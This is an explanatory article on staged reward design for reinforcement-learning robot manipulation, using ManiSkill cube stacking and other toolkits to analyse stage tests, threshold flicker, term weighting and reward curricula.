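# Stage indicators and stage skipping in multi-phase manipulation rewards

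## What a staged manipulation reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In robot manipulation, a staged reward is one whose value at each step depends on which phase, or stage, the task is in, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, lifting it, placing it or letting it go. Engineers write rewards this way because a robot rewarded only for completing the whole task will rarely complete it by chance, and so has little to learn from.

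### The running example

A gripper must pick up a red cube, set it on a green cube and let go. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* implements this task in ManiSkill, an open collection of simulated robot tasks. Both cubes are 4 cm wide and start at random positions and angles on a table. An attempt succeeds when the red cube sits on the green one within about 3.3 cm sideways and 5 mm in height of perfect alignment, has stopped moving, and is free of the robot's fingers.

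At each step, the agent observes the state s, which here includes the position and orientation of the gripper and both cubes. It then uses its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to choose an action a, a small command to the arm and fingers. The simulator computes the next state s′ and returns a reward r. An episode is one attempt from the starting layout to the end, and ManiSkill limits it to 50 steps.

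### Return, discount and the end of an episode

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. A reward of 8 that arrives 25 steps from now is worth about 6.2 today if γ is 0.99, but about 0.03 if γ is 0.8. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), which presents a method for learning staged rewards from data, used 0.8 to train its agents.

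Most staged rewards give a reward at every step the robot remains in a stage, so the return depends on how long it stays there as well as on whether it gets there. A constant reward c received at every step forever has a discounted return of c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8, a reward of 8 per step gives a return of 40.

That sum depends on whether the episode continues after success. If success terminates the episode, meaning that the task has reached a final state with no further reward, the agent collects its 8 once and the return from that point is 8, not 40. Many manipulation environments avoid this. In robosuite, a simulation toolkit for robot arms, an episode runs for a fixed number of steps whether or not the robot has succeeded, so a robot that finishes early keeps collecting the success reward. The toolkit's documentation describes this as standard practice for manipulation.

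A time limit is a different kind of ending. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains a widely used programming interface for such environments, gives the reason for having one: without it an agent might wander in circles forever. The cube does not vanish at step 50, though, and the state the clock interrupts still has a future. Learning algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return available from each state and move it towards a target built from the next reward and the next estimate. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as

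$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\,V(s')$$

where "terminated" is 1 for a true final state and 0 for a time-out. Older code used a single flag for both endings, and so treated every time-out as if nothing could follow it. For staged rewards the mistake matters, since it changes how much a long stay in any stage appears to be worth.

### Learning from success alone

The simplest reward for the cube task is 1 when the success test passes and 0 otherwise. It describes the goal exactly but is very hard to learn from, because every episode returns zero until the agent first stacks the cubes, so the agent can't tell which behaviours are better. Hypothetically, if random motion carried an untrained arm through each of the five stages one time in a hundred, the arm would complete all five once in ten billion attempts.

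Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* on nearly the same task, a simulated arm stacking one Lego brick on another in episodes of 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward for success only, their agents learned to grasp a brick and, separately, to stack a brick already in the hand. The same kind of reward produced no progress on the full task, which joins the two, so the length of the sequence was more of an obstacle than the difficulty of either part.

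The researchers then added rewards for intermediate steps. With 0.25 for holding the brick clear of the table and 1 for the finished stack, the agents learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they got no further. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

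Other groups have found the same barrier. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) ran a standard learning algorithm on block stacking with 36 simulated robots gathering data in parallel, and its learning curve stayed flat. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives staged rewards from expert videos, is still motivated by how much exploration is needed with only a terminal success signal.

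Staging is one of several ways to make such tasks learnable. Riedmiller and colleagues kept the success-only reward and had the robot practise simple side tasks, such as touching or moving a block, until it happened to stack the blocks; their method learned reliably. Popov and colleagues learned the full task from a success-only reward by starting episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller. Both approaches are attractive because they leave the task reward unchanged. Riedmiller and colleagues object that a hand-shaped reward biases the solutions an agent can find, and Popov and colleagues, who favour shaping, warn that a small mistake in it may make learning fail completely. A staged reward needs no trained controller to start from and no additional policies, but someone has to define the stages.

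### The general form

A staged reward has three ingredients. For each stage k from 1 to K there is a stage indicator c_k(s), a true-or-false test of whether the task is in, or has reached, that stage. There is usually also a within-stage term r_k(s), a number that rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the stage. A rule F then combines them:

$$R(s) = F\big(c_1(s),\dots,c_K(s);\ r_1(s),\dots,r_K(s)\big)$$

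For the two cubes, one reasonable choice looks like this.

| k | Stage | c_k is true when | r_k grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach | always | the gripper nears the red cube |
| 2 | Grasp | the red cube is between the open fingers | the fingers close |
| 3 | Lift | the fingers hold the red cube | the cube rises |
| 4 | Place | the fingers hold the cube clear of the table | the cube nears its spot on the green cube |
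| 5 | Release | the red cube rests on the green cube | the fingers open and the cube settles |

Success is tested separately from these indicators. Several indicators can be true at once, so we define the current stage k(s) as the largest k whose indicator is true. The indicators in this table mark the start of a stage. Mu and colleagues use tests that mark the end of one, such as "object is grasped", which is equivalent except that the numbering is shifted.

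A reward for this task doesn't need five stages. ManiSkill's has no separate lift stage, because it measures the cube's distance to a point above the green cube, and the robot cannot close that distance without lifting. With an empty gripper 20 cm from the red cube, the reward is about 0.48, and at 2 cm it is about 1.8. Once the fingers hold the cube, the reward jumps to between 4 and 5, depending on how near the cube is to its target. When the cube is in place but still held or still moving, the reward is between 6 and 7, and at success it is 8.

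If the designer drops the within-stage terms and pays only the stage number, the result is what Mu and colleagues call a semi-sparse reward:

$$R(s) = k(s)$$

This reward changes when the agent moves from one stage to the next but gives no guidance within a stage, so the agent gets the same reward 20 cm from the cube as it does 5 cm away. Such a reward can still help. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) trained a simulated arm to build towers and compared a reward for the finished tower with one that counted the blocks already in place. The method learned from human demonstrations in both cases. On four-block towers, its success rate rose from 1% with the finished-tower reward to 91% with the counting reward. For a variant that began some episodes partway through a demonstration, the success rate rose from 54% to 73%, so the gain depends on what other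 help the agent has.

### Three separate design choices

Descriptions of staged rewards tend to run together three decisions that a designer can make independently.

Staged rewards differ in how the program determines the stage. ManiSkill tests positions, velocities and finger contact, which the simulator supplies exactly. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), on stacking objects of awkward shapes, uses the stage terms themselves instead of separate tests. Each of its five terms produces a number between 0 and 1, and the active stage is the most advanced one whose term reaches 0.1. On a real robot, the exact position of a cube isn't available, so the program may have to estimate the stage from camera images.

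Staged rewards also differ in how they combine their terms. A summed reward adds the terms of all stages at every step. For example, robosuite's task in which two arms lift a pot adds terms for lifting the pot, reaching its handles and touching them. A highest-stage reward, such as ManiSkill's, gives the value for the most advanced stage currently satisfied. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) takes the largest of three terms for lifting an object out of a box: up to 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping, and up to 0.5 for lifting, with a bonus of 150 at success. Without the bonus, an arm that holds the object at the target height receives 0.5 per step. If the same three terms were summed, it would receive 0.95.

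A designer may also gate a reward term, switching it on only while an earlier stage's indicator is true. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), where robots pick up and carry an object by its handles, rewards opening the gripper only from stage 5 onwards. It also adds a small reward equal to the current stage number, which makes a semi-sparse reward one part of the total.

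The remaining choice is whether a stage indicator can turn off again after it has turned on. ManiSkill uses recomputed flags, which it evaluates from the current state at every step. If the red cube slips out of the fingers halfway to the green one, the reward falls from above 4 to below 2 on the next step. A latched flag stays true for the rest of the episode once it has become true, so the robot would keep receiving the grasp reward after dropping the cube. The phrase "highest stage reached" is ambiguous because it can mean the highest stage satisfied now or the highest satisfied at any time since the episode began.

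Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier events. Recomputed flags satisfy this assumption, and so does potential-based shaping, which rewards the discounted change in some function of the state. A latched flag violates it because the flag depends on earlier events, unless the designer adds the flag to the state that the agent observes. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that emit rewards, store this kind of memory explicitly.

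### Four failures

Staged rewards have four common failures, all of which can occur in the cube task. An agent stalls when it settles in a middle stage, for instance by holding the red cube above the green one until time runs out. It repeats when it undoes a stage and does it again to collect the reward a second time, for instance by dropping the cube and picking it up again. A stage indicator flickers when it switches rapidly between true and false while the robot hardly moves, which makes the reward jump up and down. Stage skipping is getting a later stage's reward without doing an earlier stage, as when the robot tips the cube on its edge and the cube passes the height test for being lifted.

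## Computing the stage from simulator state

Most stage indicators compare one number from the simulator, such as a distance, speed or contact force, with a threshold the designer picked. Six such tests cover most pick-and-place tasks, and each gives the wrong result in some situations.

### The usual tests

To decide whether the gripper has reached the object, the program checks whether the object's centre is within a threshold distance of the point midway between the fingertips. With a threshold of 2.5 cm, a gripper hovering 5 mm above a 4 cm cube passes without having its fingers around it, because the cube's centre is only 2 cm below its top face. With long objects, the test can reject a successful grasp. A gripper holding a hammer by the end of its handle may be 15 cm from the hammer's centre, so it fails any tight threshold.

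The grasp test uses contact forces and usually requires both fingers to press on the object, which excludes a gripper that only pushes the cube from one side. Some versions also limit the angle of the force or set a minimum for it, and the right minimum depends on weight and friction. In its *Joint Parameter Tuning Example*, NVIDIA calculates that holding a 5 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 166 N, or 83 N per finger. The same formula gives about 1 N per finger for a 4 cm cube as dense as water, which weighs 64 g. A threshold of 0.5 N would count that cube as held while it slid out of the fingers, but would be adequate with a friction coefficient of 0.8.

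Contact forces also depend on how the simulator models touch. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands, along with the simulators they use. In MuJoCo, one of the most common, a sliding contact can carry force across a small gap, so a force test can come out true before the surfaces meet. Simplified collision shapes cause the reverse error, because a shape that fills in a hollow keeps the fingertip away from a surface that looks reachable in the rendered image. Sometimes the fault is in the set-up. In *Get_actor_dof_forces shows only small forces*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, fastblizzard wanted to detect grasps from the forces on the finger joints but got readings of about 0.002 every time, so a grasp test built on them would never be true.

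The lift test compares the object's height with its height at the start of the episode, because measuring from the table would make the test true at once for a tall object. The centre of a 4 cm cube rises 0.8 cm when the robot tips it onto an edge and 1.5 cm when it balances on a corner, so a 2 cm threshold excludes both, but a 1 cm threshold excludes only the edge. The centre of a bottle 20 cm long and 6 cm wide rises 7 cm when the robot stands it upright, and neither threshold excludes this. The object's height also doesn't indicate what is holding it up. According to the appendix of D-Grasp, a grasping method that Abuelsamen cites, an object can become entangled in the simulated hand and be unable to fall. The test is wrongly false when the robot takes an object off a shelf and carries it downwards.

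For placement, the program measures the distance from the object to its goal. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines PickCube, a simpler task than stacking, in which the robot carries one cube to a target point in the air or on the table. The cube counts as placed when its centre is within 2.5 cm of the target, regardless of its orientation or how it got there. Because the cube and the target both start at random positions, a geometric estimate is that the cube already counts as placed in roughly one start in 400.

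Stacking needs separate sideways and vertical tolerances. The two-cube task's 3.3 cm sideways tolerance is more than half a cube's width, so the red cube can pass with its centre beyond the green cube's edge, where it would topple if released. The 5 mm height tolerance is tight but allows for the slight overlap that simulators permit between touching objects. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid*, for a three-cube task, requires only a height difference of more than 2 cm, which a cube hovering far above its place satisfies.

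The remaining two tests catch most of these errors. One checks that things have come to rest, using either the object's speed or the robot's. The stacking task requires the red cube to move slower than 1 cm per second and rotate slower than 0.5 radians per second. According to a comment in ManiSkill's code, simulation on graphics processors can report a high rotation speed for a cube that is hardly turning, which makes the test fail wrongly. PickCube checks only the robot, whose joints must move slower than 0.2 radians per second. Since its success test doesn't check whether the cube is held or still, a cube thrown through the target region would briefly pass if the arm had already stopped.

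The other test checks that the gripper has let go. The program can read the opening between the fingers, but this test is also true before the robot has grasped anything, so it has to be combined with the placement test. The program can also treat "released" as the opposite of "grasped", as the stacking task does. This reverses the errors of the force test, so a grip too weak to count as a grasp counts as a release, even if one finger is still propping the cube up.

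### Thresholds in published work

Published thresholds for counting an object as lifted vary widely. Among the grasping success tests that Abuelsamen collected, DexGraspVLA requires the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while Omnigrasp requires half a second in simulation. DexVerse counts a cube as picked up once it is 20 cm above its starting height. These tests score the finished policy and may differ from the ones inside its reward. DexTrack, a method for following recorded human motions, reports success under two sets of thresholds, and the choice between them can change the success rate for the same attempts by nearly twenty percentage points.

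Some designers tighten the tolerance during training. DexPBT, which trains hands and arms together, starts with a tolerance of 7.5 cm and multiplies it by 0.9 at intervals, once the agent has logged three successes, until it reaches 1 cm. An untrained agent therefore gets some successes to learn from, and the final policy still has to be precise.

The thresholds in a paper also sometimes differ from those in its code. Abuelsamen compared papers with their code where it was available and found that 8 of 63 papers didn't match their released code. The UniDexGrasp paper, for instance, describes a weighted sum of reaching, lifting and moving terms, but the released function switches between fixed values when the state crosses certain thresholds, and the paper's weights don't appear in it. These differences don't show that the published results are wrong, since released code is often a later version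 or a general default.

Abuelsamen took the notes on each paper for this comparison with help from a language model, and missed some values. The survey first listed DexPoint, a grasping method, as a mismatch on the height test because its lift reward seemed to omit the starting height. Abuelsamen withdrew the claim after the corresponding author replied, because the code subtracts the resting height in a line that the survey had missed. The reply also explained that the code's 2 cm lift bonus stops the agent from earning height reward by tilting objects that have no flat side to rest on.

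### Privileged state

All six tests rely at least partly on privileged state, meaning exact quantities that a simulator supplies but a real robot can't observe directly, such as an object's position, its velocity and the forces on it. A real robot can measure its own joint angles accurately, but it has to estimate the rest from cameras, and its hand often blocks the view.

The errors in those estimates can exceed the thresholds. EgoZero, which learns from video filmed by people wearing cameras, reports errors of more than 5 cm in the best depth-estimation models it tested, twice the PickCube tolerance. Force sensors exist, but only 8 of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey used a policy that reads touch sensors on a physical hand. Their sensitivity also drifts with wear. On one open-hardware hand, a fresh fingertip sensor registered contact at 0.05 N, while a worn one registered it only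 at 6.38 N.

Robots often do without a true grasp test. According to a comment in the PickCube code, some people approximate one by checking whether the gripper can close fully, since something must be in the way if it can't. This check fails for very thin objects and can't tell the right object from the wrong one. *Detecting Contact on the Gripper for Stretch RE1*, a thread started by Edelio_Taboada on the forum for a commercial mobile robot, describes an even simpler approach. The robot's grasping demonstration estimated the object's size by camera, closed the gripper to match and assumed that it had the object.

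This is less of a problem when the indicator serves only the reward, because a trained policy chooses actions without computing the reward. Two common methods use privileged state only during training. In one, only the value estimate V(s) uses privileged state, and the policy's inputs are limited to what the robot will observe. In the other, engineers train one policy on privileged state, then train a second to imitate it from camera images and joint angles. Abuelsamen counts 54 methods trained by reinforcement learning on privileged state, and about half of them add the imitation step.

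There are exceptions. If the policy observes an indicator, the robot needs that indicator too. PickCube, for example, includes the exact grasp flag in the agent's observations even when the agent otherwise works from images. A robot that continues to learn on real hardware also has to estimate the stage to compute its reward. If the policy doesn't observe the quantity that triggers a reward, two situations that look identical to it can give different rewards, so the reward seems partly random.

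### Flicker at a threshold

When the robot holds the cube near the threshold of a yes-or-no test, movements of a millimetre can flip the stage indicator back and forth. The cube is rarely still even in simulation, because the agent varies its actions to explore and the contact calculations introduce small errors.

PickCube shows how large the effect can be. Its reward adds up to 1 for having the gripper near the cube, 1 for a grasp, and, while the grasp lasts, a placement term of 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance to the target in metres. At success, the total becomes 5. Suppose the robot holds the cube firmly with its arm still. Just outside 2.5 cm the reward is

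$$1 + 1 + (1 - \tanh(0.125)) \approx 2.88$$

and just inside it is 5. Moving 2 mm changes the placement term by about 0.01, while crossing the threshold changes the reward by 2.12.

Now suppose the cube's average distance is 2.4 cm and each step's reading has independent position noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The reading exceeds 2.5 cm on 31% of steps. Over a 50-step episode, the indicator flips about 21 times and the reward averages 4.35 instead of 5, even though the robot's behavior doesn't change.

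If the cube really moves and the agent observes the movement, the value estimate has to fit a sharp drop at the success threshold. With γ = 0.8, and if the episode continues after success, staying just inside the threshold is worth 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, while staying just outside is worth about 14. Neural networks tend to smooth over such drops, so the estimate is too low just inside and too high just outside. These errors spread because each state's estimate is part of the learning target for the states before it.

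If the noise is only in the measurement, the same true position sometimes gives a reward of 5 and sometimes 2.88. The average reward then rises gradually across the boundary. Moving the cube 1 mm closer, from 2.4 to 2.3 cm, raises the average by about 0.32 per step, but individual rewards vary by about 0.9 around their mean. It takes around fifteen samples at each position before the difference between the two averages is as large as the noise in that difference.

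An agent can often avoid flicker by moving further inside the threshold. At 2 cm, the reading fails on only 0.6% of steps. Flicker lasts longer when the task leaves no room to do this, as when a light grip keeps the force near the minimum or a stacked cube rests close to its height tolerance.

The jump may also involve more than one term. In the household simulator OmniGibson, *grasp_reward* rewards closeness between gripper and object until the robot grasps the object. It then adds a grasp bonus and rewards closeness between the object and the robot's torso instead. If the distance coefficient is 1, the gripper is 3 cm from the object's centre and the object is 80 cm from the torso, the distance term drops from 0.97 to 0.45 on grasping. The total reward therefore falls when the robot succeeds, unless the bonus exceeds 0.52. If the grasp flag flickers, the bonus and the distance term both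 switch with it.

### Reducing flicker

The first remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to turn the indicator on and a looser one to turn it off. Abuelsamen describes a simulated touch sensor that registers contact when the two surfaces overlap by more than 0.5 mm and drops it when the overlap falls below 0.2 mm. In the PickCube example, the indicator could turn on at 2.5 cm and off at 3 cm. At a true distance of 2.4 cm, a reading would then have to be 6 mm too high to turn the indicator off, which happens on about one step in 740.

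With hysteresis, the reward between 2.5 and 3 cm depends on whether the indicator was already on, so it is no longer Markovian unless the agent also observes the indicator. Hysteresis also loosens the tolerance in practice, because an agent can bring the cube to 2.5 cm, let it drift out to 2.9 cm and still receive the full reward. A latched flag is the extreme case because it never turns off.

A second remedy is to require the test to pass for several steps in a row. Bench2Dex, a benchmark for two-handed tasks, requires its final condition to hold continuously for a set time, which rejects momentary contacts. The requirement matters most when success ends the episode. In the noisy example, a cube held at 2.6 cm, outside the target, has an 84% chance of passing the test at least once in five steps, but a 0.3% chance of passing it five times in a row.

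Requiring five consecutive readings delays the reward, and five steps are a tenth of a PickCube episode. The requirement can also be too strict, since a cube at 2.4 cm passes five consecutive readings only 16% of the time. It also needs a step counter, which raises the same memory problem as hysteresis.

The third remedy replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For the 2.5 cm threshold, one choice is

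$$\tilde c(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - 2.5)/w}}$$

with d in centimetres and w setting the width of the transition. If w is 0.5 cm and the success bonus of 2.12 is multiplied by this number, a cube at 2.4 cm earns a bonus of 1.17. A 2 mm error moves it between about 0.95 and 1.37, a much smaller change than the full 2.12. No memory is needed, so the reward stays Markovian.

A smooth test has no clear boundary. A cube at 3.5 cm now earns about 0.25 per step for a placement that hasn't happened, and one at 2 cm earns only 73% of the bonus. The designer also has to tune the width w. Multiplying smooth tests together shrinks the reward further. If a later term depends on three tests and each is at 0.55, the term keeps only 17% of its value. Reporting whether the task succeeded still requires a binary test.

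### Flicker and deliberate repetition

An indicator that keeps switching on and off may be flickering, or the agent may be moving the cube out of the target and back because it gets a reward for each return. Flicker comes from the indicator's test, and it lowers the agent's total when the reward is given at every step. In the PickCube example, the agent gets 4.35 per step with flicker and 5 when it holds the cube well inside the target. When the repetition is deliberate, the agent gets more reward from repeating the movement than from staying still.

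Hysteresis largely eliminates flicker because small disturbances no longer reach the second threshold. But an agent that gains reward from repetition learns to move the cube further, so the designer has to change the reward as well as the stage test.

If the reward includes a bonus each time the indicator turns on, the agent collects it about ten times in 50 steps through noise alone when the cube is at 2.4 cm, but about once when the cube is at 2 cm. The agent then has a reason to hold the cube at the edge of the target, where the test is least reliable.

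## Adding the stage terms together

The simplest way to combine stage terms is to add them. A summed reward gives each term a weight, a fixed number that sets how much the term counts:

$$R(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(s)$$

Gating multiplies a term by g_k, which is 1 when an earlier stage's test is true and 0 otherwise:

$$R(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(s)\, r_k(s)$$

Most distance terms in these sums have the form 1 − tanh(d/σ), as in the tutorial code of NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*. The term equals 1 when the distance d is zero and falls towards 0 as d grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ at 20 cm, the term is 0.24 at a distance of 20 cm and 0.90 at 2 cm. With σ at 10 cm, the values are 0.04 and 0.80.

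Gating matters most for a term that can increase without the earlier stages being completed. Suppose the two cubes start 20 cm apart, the reach and grasp terms each have a weight of 1, and the place term has a weight of 3. Without a gate, a robot that grasps the red cube in place gets a reward of about 2.69 per step. A robot that drags the red cube along the table between open fingers until it touches the green one gets about 3.17, because the red cube is less than 6 cm from its target position. If the place term switches on only when the red cube is off the table, grasping earns 2 per step and dragging earns 1.

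A gate also changes the value of the stage that opens it, because completing that stage adds the gated term's current value to the reward. *Text2Reward* (2023), in which a language model writes reward code, includes a reward for lifting a cube by 20 cm. The code gives at most 1 for reaching and 1 for a grasp, and while the grasp lasts it adds a lift term that depends on the distance to the target height. That term is already 0.24 with the cube on the table, so a grasp adds 1.24 to the reward.

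### Weights in two lifting tasks

In robosuite's Lift task, one arm picks up a cube from a table. The documentation lists a reaching term between 0 and 1, a grasping term of 0.25 and a lifting term of 1. The terms add up to at most 2.25, and by default robosuite divides the sum by 2.25 so that the reward is at most 1 per step.

An arm that holds the cube on the table without lifting it gets up to 0.56 per step. Over the default episode of 1,000 steps, it can score up to 556 out of a possible 1,000 without a success, so a high score doesn't show that the robot can lift the cube. The lifting term is smaller than the other two combined, but this isn't a problem because lifting a held cube reduces neither of them.

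Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's toolkit for training robots in simulation, has a longer version in which a Franka arm must also carry the cube to a target position. Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026) adapted this task in *FOCUS*, which trains robots to work from camera images, and published their reward code. The weights are 10 for reaching, 8 for grasping, 15 for having the cube off the table, 5 for a term that rises with height, and 16 and 10 for two terms that track the target. The tracking terms apply only when the cube is high enough. If each term runs from 0 to 1, the robot earns up to 18 per step by grasping the cube on the table and up to 64 by holding it at the target.

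MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents a similar task in another simulator, with very different reward weights. Lifting the cube has a weight of 30, twenty times the 1.5 for approaching it. In the adapted Isaac Lab task, the lifting weight is one and a half times the reaching weight. MotrixLab also uses weights of 10 for coarse tracking of the target, 20 for fine tracking, 10 for a term covering the last 20 cm, and 200 for a bonus for getting close.

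Weights are comparable only if the terms have the same range. *GOTT* (2026), a method for controlling different robot hands, gives distance a weight of 16 and lifting a weight of 1. But its lifting term is 100 times the height gained in metres, with the height capped at 5 cm, so it can contribute 5 per step. The robot receives this reward only while grasping the object, and the cap means it gains nothing extra by throwing the object upwards.

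### When progress lowers the reward

In a sum, the robot keeps receiving the terms for finished stages as long as those terms stay high. A step forward raises the total only if the gain in the later term outweighs every loss in the earlier ones:

$$w_j\,\Delta r_j > \sum_{k \neq j} w_k \cdot (\text{drop in } r_k)$$

The two-cube task shows how this can fail. The reach and place terms are 1 − tanh(5d), with d in metres, and the grasp term is 1 while the fingers hold the cube. The lift term is the height gained divided by 10 cm, capped at 1, and the place term is on only when the cube is at least 2 cm up. The release term is 1 when the red cube rests on the green one with the fingers open around it. Its weight is always 5, which more than makes up for the grasp term the robot loses by letting go. A later section covers this conflict. The table shows the total per step when the other weights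 are all 1, and when either the lift or the place weight is raised to 3.

| Situation | All others 1 | Lift weight 3 | Place weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the red cube | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gripper at the red cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Holding it 10 cm up | 3.22 | 5.22 | 3.66 |
| Holding it 10 cm up, above the green cube | 3.71 | 5.71 | 5.13 |
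| Holding it in place on the green cube | 3.40 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Released on the green cube | 7.40 | 8.20 | 9.40 |

In the first two columns of totals, the reward falls when the robot lowers the cube into place. Lowering it 6 cm reduces the lift term by 0.6 and raises the place term by only 0.29, so the reward rises only if the place weight is more than about 2.06 times the lift weight. If a designer triples the lift weight because the robot won't lift the cube, the later drop grows from 0.31 to 1.51. Making the lift term reach its maximum at 4 cm, the height of the finished stack, removes the conflict without changing any weight.

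Despite the drop, lowering and releasing the cube can still be worth more than hovering. With γ = 0.8 and all the other weights at 1, hovering forever is worth about 18.5, while lowering the cube, holding it in place for three steps and then releasing it is worth about 27.2. But the agent's value estimates can't reflect this until it has found the release reward, and until then it earns less each time it lowers the cube.

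*Isaac Gym* (2021), which describes an earlier NVIDIA simulator, uses much steeper weights for a similar stacking task: 0.1 for reaching, 1.5 for lifting, 2 for aligning the cubes and 16 for a finished stack. In the code, which *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reproduces, the stack reward replaces the other terms instead of adding to them. Those terms total at most 3.6, so finishing always gives a higher reward than any earlier stage.

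The lift test in that code can still make the reward drop. It requires the top cube's centre to be higher above the table than the cube's width plus 4 cm. For a 4 cm cube the threshold is 8 cm, but the centre of a 4 cm cube resting on another 4 cm cube is only 6 cm up. Lowering the cube into place would switch off the lift and alignment terms, and the reward would fall from at least 1.5 to at most 0.1 until the gripper moved more than 4 cm away. To avoid this with a 4 cm top cube, the bottom cube has to be taller than 6 cm.

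### Interference and tuning

Some terms conflict by design. *GOTT* rewards the robot for not sliding or rotating the object while the fingers make contact, although the robot has to move the object soon after. The weights on the sliding and rotation terms start at 10 and change during training, while the weights for distance, contact and lifting stay fixed. MotrixLab penalises jerky and fast motion, and multiplies both penalties by 1,000 after 10,000 steps, presumably so that they don't suppress early exploration.

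Terms can also interfere because of their size. The agent learns from the total reward, so variation in a heavily weighted term can hide a change in a lightly weighted one. If the reach weight is 20 and the place weight is 1, holding the cube 1 cm off-centre changes the reward by about 1, while bringing it 1 cm closer to its target changes the reward by at most 0.05.

Giving the later stage a larger weight isn't always enough to get the robot to complete it. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), a language model wrote a reward for lifting a cube with a weight of 0.5 on grasping and 1 on lifting. The trained robot never succeeded. The language model's diagnosis was that the robot had learned to grasp reliably and collect that reward without lifting. It then increased the lift reward and made it proportional to height. The diagnosis is plausible,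 but it is based on averaged training statistics, not on an experiment that changed one weight at a time.

Each added term makes tuning harder. The adapted Isaac Lab reward has six weights, but mostly their ratios matter, so there are effectively five numbers to choose. Testing three values of each would take 243 training runs. Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* reports that one run of a similar task takes about six hours on a single workstation graphics card, so the full search would take about 61 days. In practice, designers adjust a few weights at a time, but this can miss good combinations because the best value of one weight depends on the others.

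The total reward is also a poor guide during tuning because it can rise while the robot improves only at the early stages. Arm's *Move from locomotion to interaction*, a tutorial on training the standard Isaac Lab lift task, advises watching the logged value of the lifting term. It warns that the arm may still fail to lift consistently after a first run, which defaults to 1,500 training iterations.

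### Weights that follow the robot's progress

Instead of tuning fixed weights, designers can change the weights as the robot learns. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* does this for four-legged, one-armed robots that carry a box alone or in pairs. The researchers divided the task into seven stages, and each stage's terms reward the robot for moving towards the next stage.

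| Stage | What its terms reward | Maximum weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gripper above a handle at the right angle | 2 |
| 1 | Gripper lowered to the handle; handle grasped; matching grip command | 20; 10; 0.2 |
| 2 | Box raised | 100 |
| 3 | Speed towards the goal; closeness to the goal | 50; 50 |
| 4 | Box lowered | 100 |
| 5 | Gripper opening | 100 |
| 6 | Box released at the goal; current stage number; arm back in its default pose | 100; 2; 20 |

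Every episode begins in stage 0. The robot must meet set conditions to advance and can't skip stages. It can return to an earlier stage during pickup and release, which gives it practice at recovering from a bad grasp.

The weights stay constant within an episode and change between episodes. If the last episode ended in a given stage, the algorithm multiplies the weights of that stage's terms by a factor K and divides all the others by K:

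$$\rho_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(K\rho_j,\ \mu_j) & \text{if term } j \text{ belongs to the stage where the last episode ended} \\ \max(\rho_j / K,\ \mu_{\min}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ρ_j is the current weight of term j, μ_j is its maximum from the table, and μ_min is a small minimum that all terms share. If K were 1.2, a weight would rise from 1 to 100 in 26 episodes. Once a robot completes stage 6 in five consecutive episodes, the weights become fixed for the rest of training.

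Because μ_min is above zero, the total always includes the rewards for later stages. Robots can therefore start learning a later stage before they have mastered the earlier ones, and can learn to overlap stages, for example by moving towards the goal while still lifting.

The rule also separates terms that would otherwise cancel. At their maximum weights, the terms for raising and lowering the box each change by 100 per metre in opposite directions, so their sum would not reward moving the box up or down. The curriculum strengthens one while weakening the other. Training still slowed once the robots had to learn to lower the box, because lowering conflicts with the lifting they had already learned, and some robots went back to stopping before the goal. The rule then raised the stage 3 weights again, which the researchers credit with getting the robots past the bottleneck.

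In 500 simulated trials, a single robot using the new method delivered the box in 93.6% of attempts and took 10.78 seconds on average. The best competing method, which trains a separate policy for each stage, reached 91.2% and took 13.25 seconds, so the new method took 18.6% less time. The difference in success rate is small enough to be due to chance. Delivery meant getting the box within half a metre of the goal, which is a loose standard. On real hardware, a single robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials. A pair succeeded in its first 3 trials. In 3 more, it carried the box to the goal but stalled before setting it down because the position-tracking system dropped out.

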